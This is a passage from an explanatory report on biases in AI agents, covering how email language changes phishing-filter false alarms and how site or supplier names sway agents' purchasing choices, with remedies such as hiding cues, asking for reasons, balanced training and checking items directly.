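Claude raised the fewest false alarms on English emails, but ten times as many after the emails were translated. A company that tested its filter only in English would have missed this increase. Translation may have made some emails read awkwardly, and awkward writing is a common sign of phishing, so the language may not account for the whole increase. The test included only nine phishing emails, too few to tell whether Claude's extra suspicion helped it catch more attacks.

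The language of the request can also affect the agent's answer. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one example in which GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 when asked in English and 10 out of 10 when asked in Chinese. An importer with offices in two countries should test its agent in the languages of both.

No published test seems to have varied a supplier's nationality and recorded which supplier an agent bought from. The search experiments by Song and colleagues come closest. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers and chose among the results. Every model favoured some websites over others when their items met the same requirements. When a favoured site's item met one requirement fewer than a disfavoured site's, and the agent chose only one of the two, it typically chose the worse item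 68% of the time. When the disfavoured site had the worse item, the agent typically chose that item 2% of the time.

Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of items and left the text alone, because the favoured sites' items could have been better in ways that the requirements missed. For shopping, an item's chance of selection was between 19 and 65 percentage points higher under a favoured name, depending on the model. The name therefore had an effect, but not necessarily a mistaken one, because a well-known shop may offer easier refunds. Khan and colleagues also found signs that models used names sensibly. One of their models chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

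The models' choices were also similar. For ten of the 12 most common sites, no model favoured the site while another avoided it. If one agent avoids a supplier, most others may therefore avoid it too, making it much harder for the supplier to build a track record elsewhere.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to hide the cue. When Song and colleagues hid web addresses and site names, the preference for favoured sites and the aversion to disfavoured ones both shrank by about 6 points. But hiding a sender's address would also hide a channel mismatch, which can be a strong warning sign. The harness can avoid this loss by replacing the freight firm's name and country with the relevant facts, such as "supplier for six years, 60 clean files, address matches the register". A separate program could check sanctions. The file's language may still reveal the country.

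Telling a model not to be biased is easy but unreliable. Khan and colleagues found that it did little when they tried it on news articles, and sometimes made the preference stronger. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, which changed almost nothing. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but that replaces one generalisation with another, which may be false. Liao and Cao had more success when they told a model to ignore the news outlet and judge an article by its evidence. This may have worked because it gave the model something else to judge by.

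A developer can also require the model to give a reason. *MortarBench* asked models to state their assumptions about each transaction and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and its software then dropped the low ratings. For personal names, the average gap between English and other languages fell from 58 points to 33. GPT-5.5's gap disappeared, but Claude's didn't change. For company names, the gap grew in both Claude and Kimi.

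Asking an agent for its reasons takes time, and a fluent reason may only be an excuse. DeepSeek clearly explained its 0% rating for the Chinese author. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased the differences between languages. It would be more useful to make the agent name the documented rate it is relying on, so the harness can check whether the rate exists.

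Developers could also change the training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, with invented shop names attached. When one shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. This balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon, but it could also teach a model to ignore real differences in safety.

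Checking the item itself is the best remedy when there is time, because it reduces the need to guess from the item's group. Song and colleagues noticed that models often justified a favoured shop by assuming it was cheap when the listing gave no price. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five tested models, by 3 to 28 points. For files, the equivalent check is a scan, a hash comparison or a run in isolation, whatever the file's origin.

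These checks take time and computing power, so somebody has to decide whose files to check. If the importer scans only foreign-owned firms' files, it will find malware only there, and its records will seem to justify suspecting those firms. It should scan every file if it can, and otherwise scan a random sample from every group.
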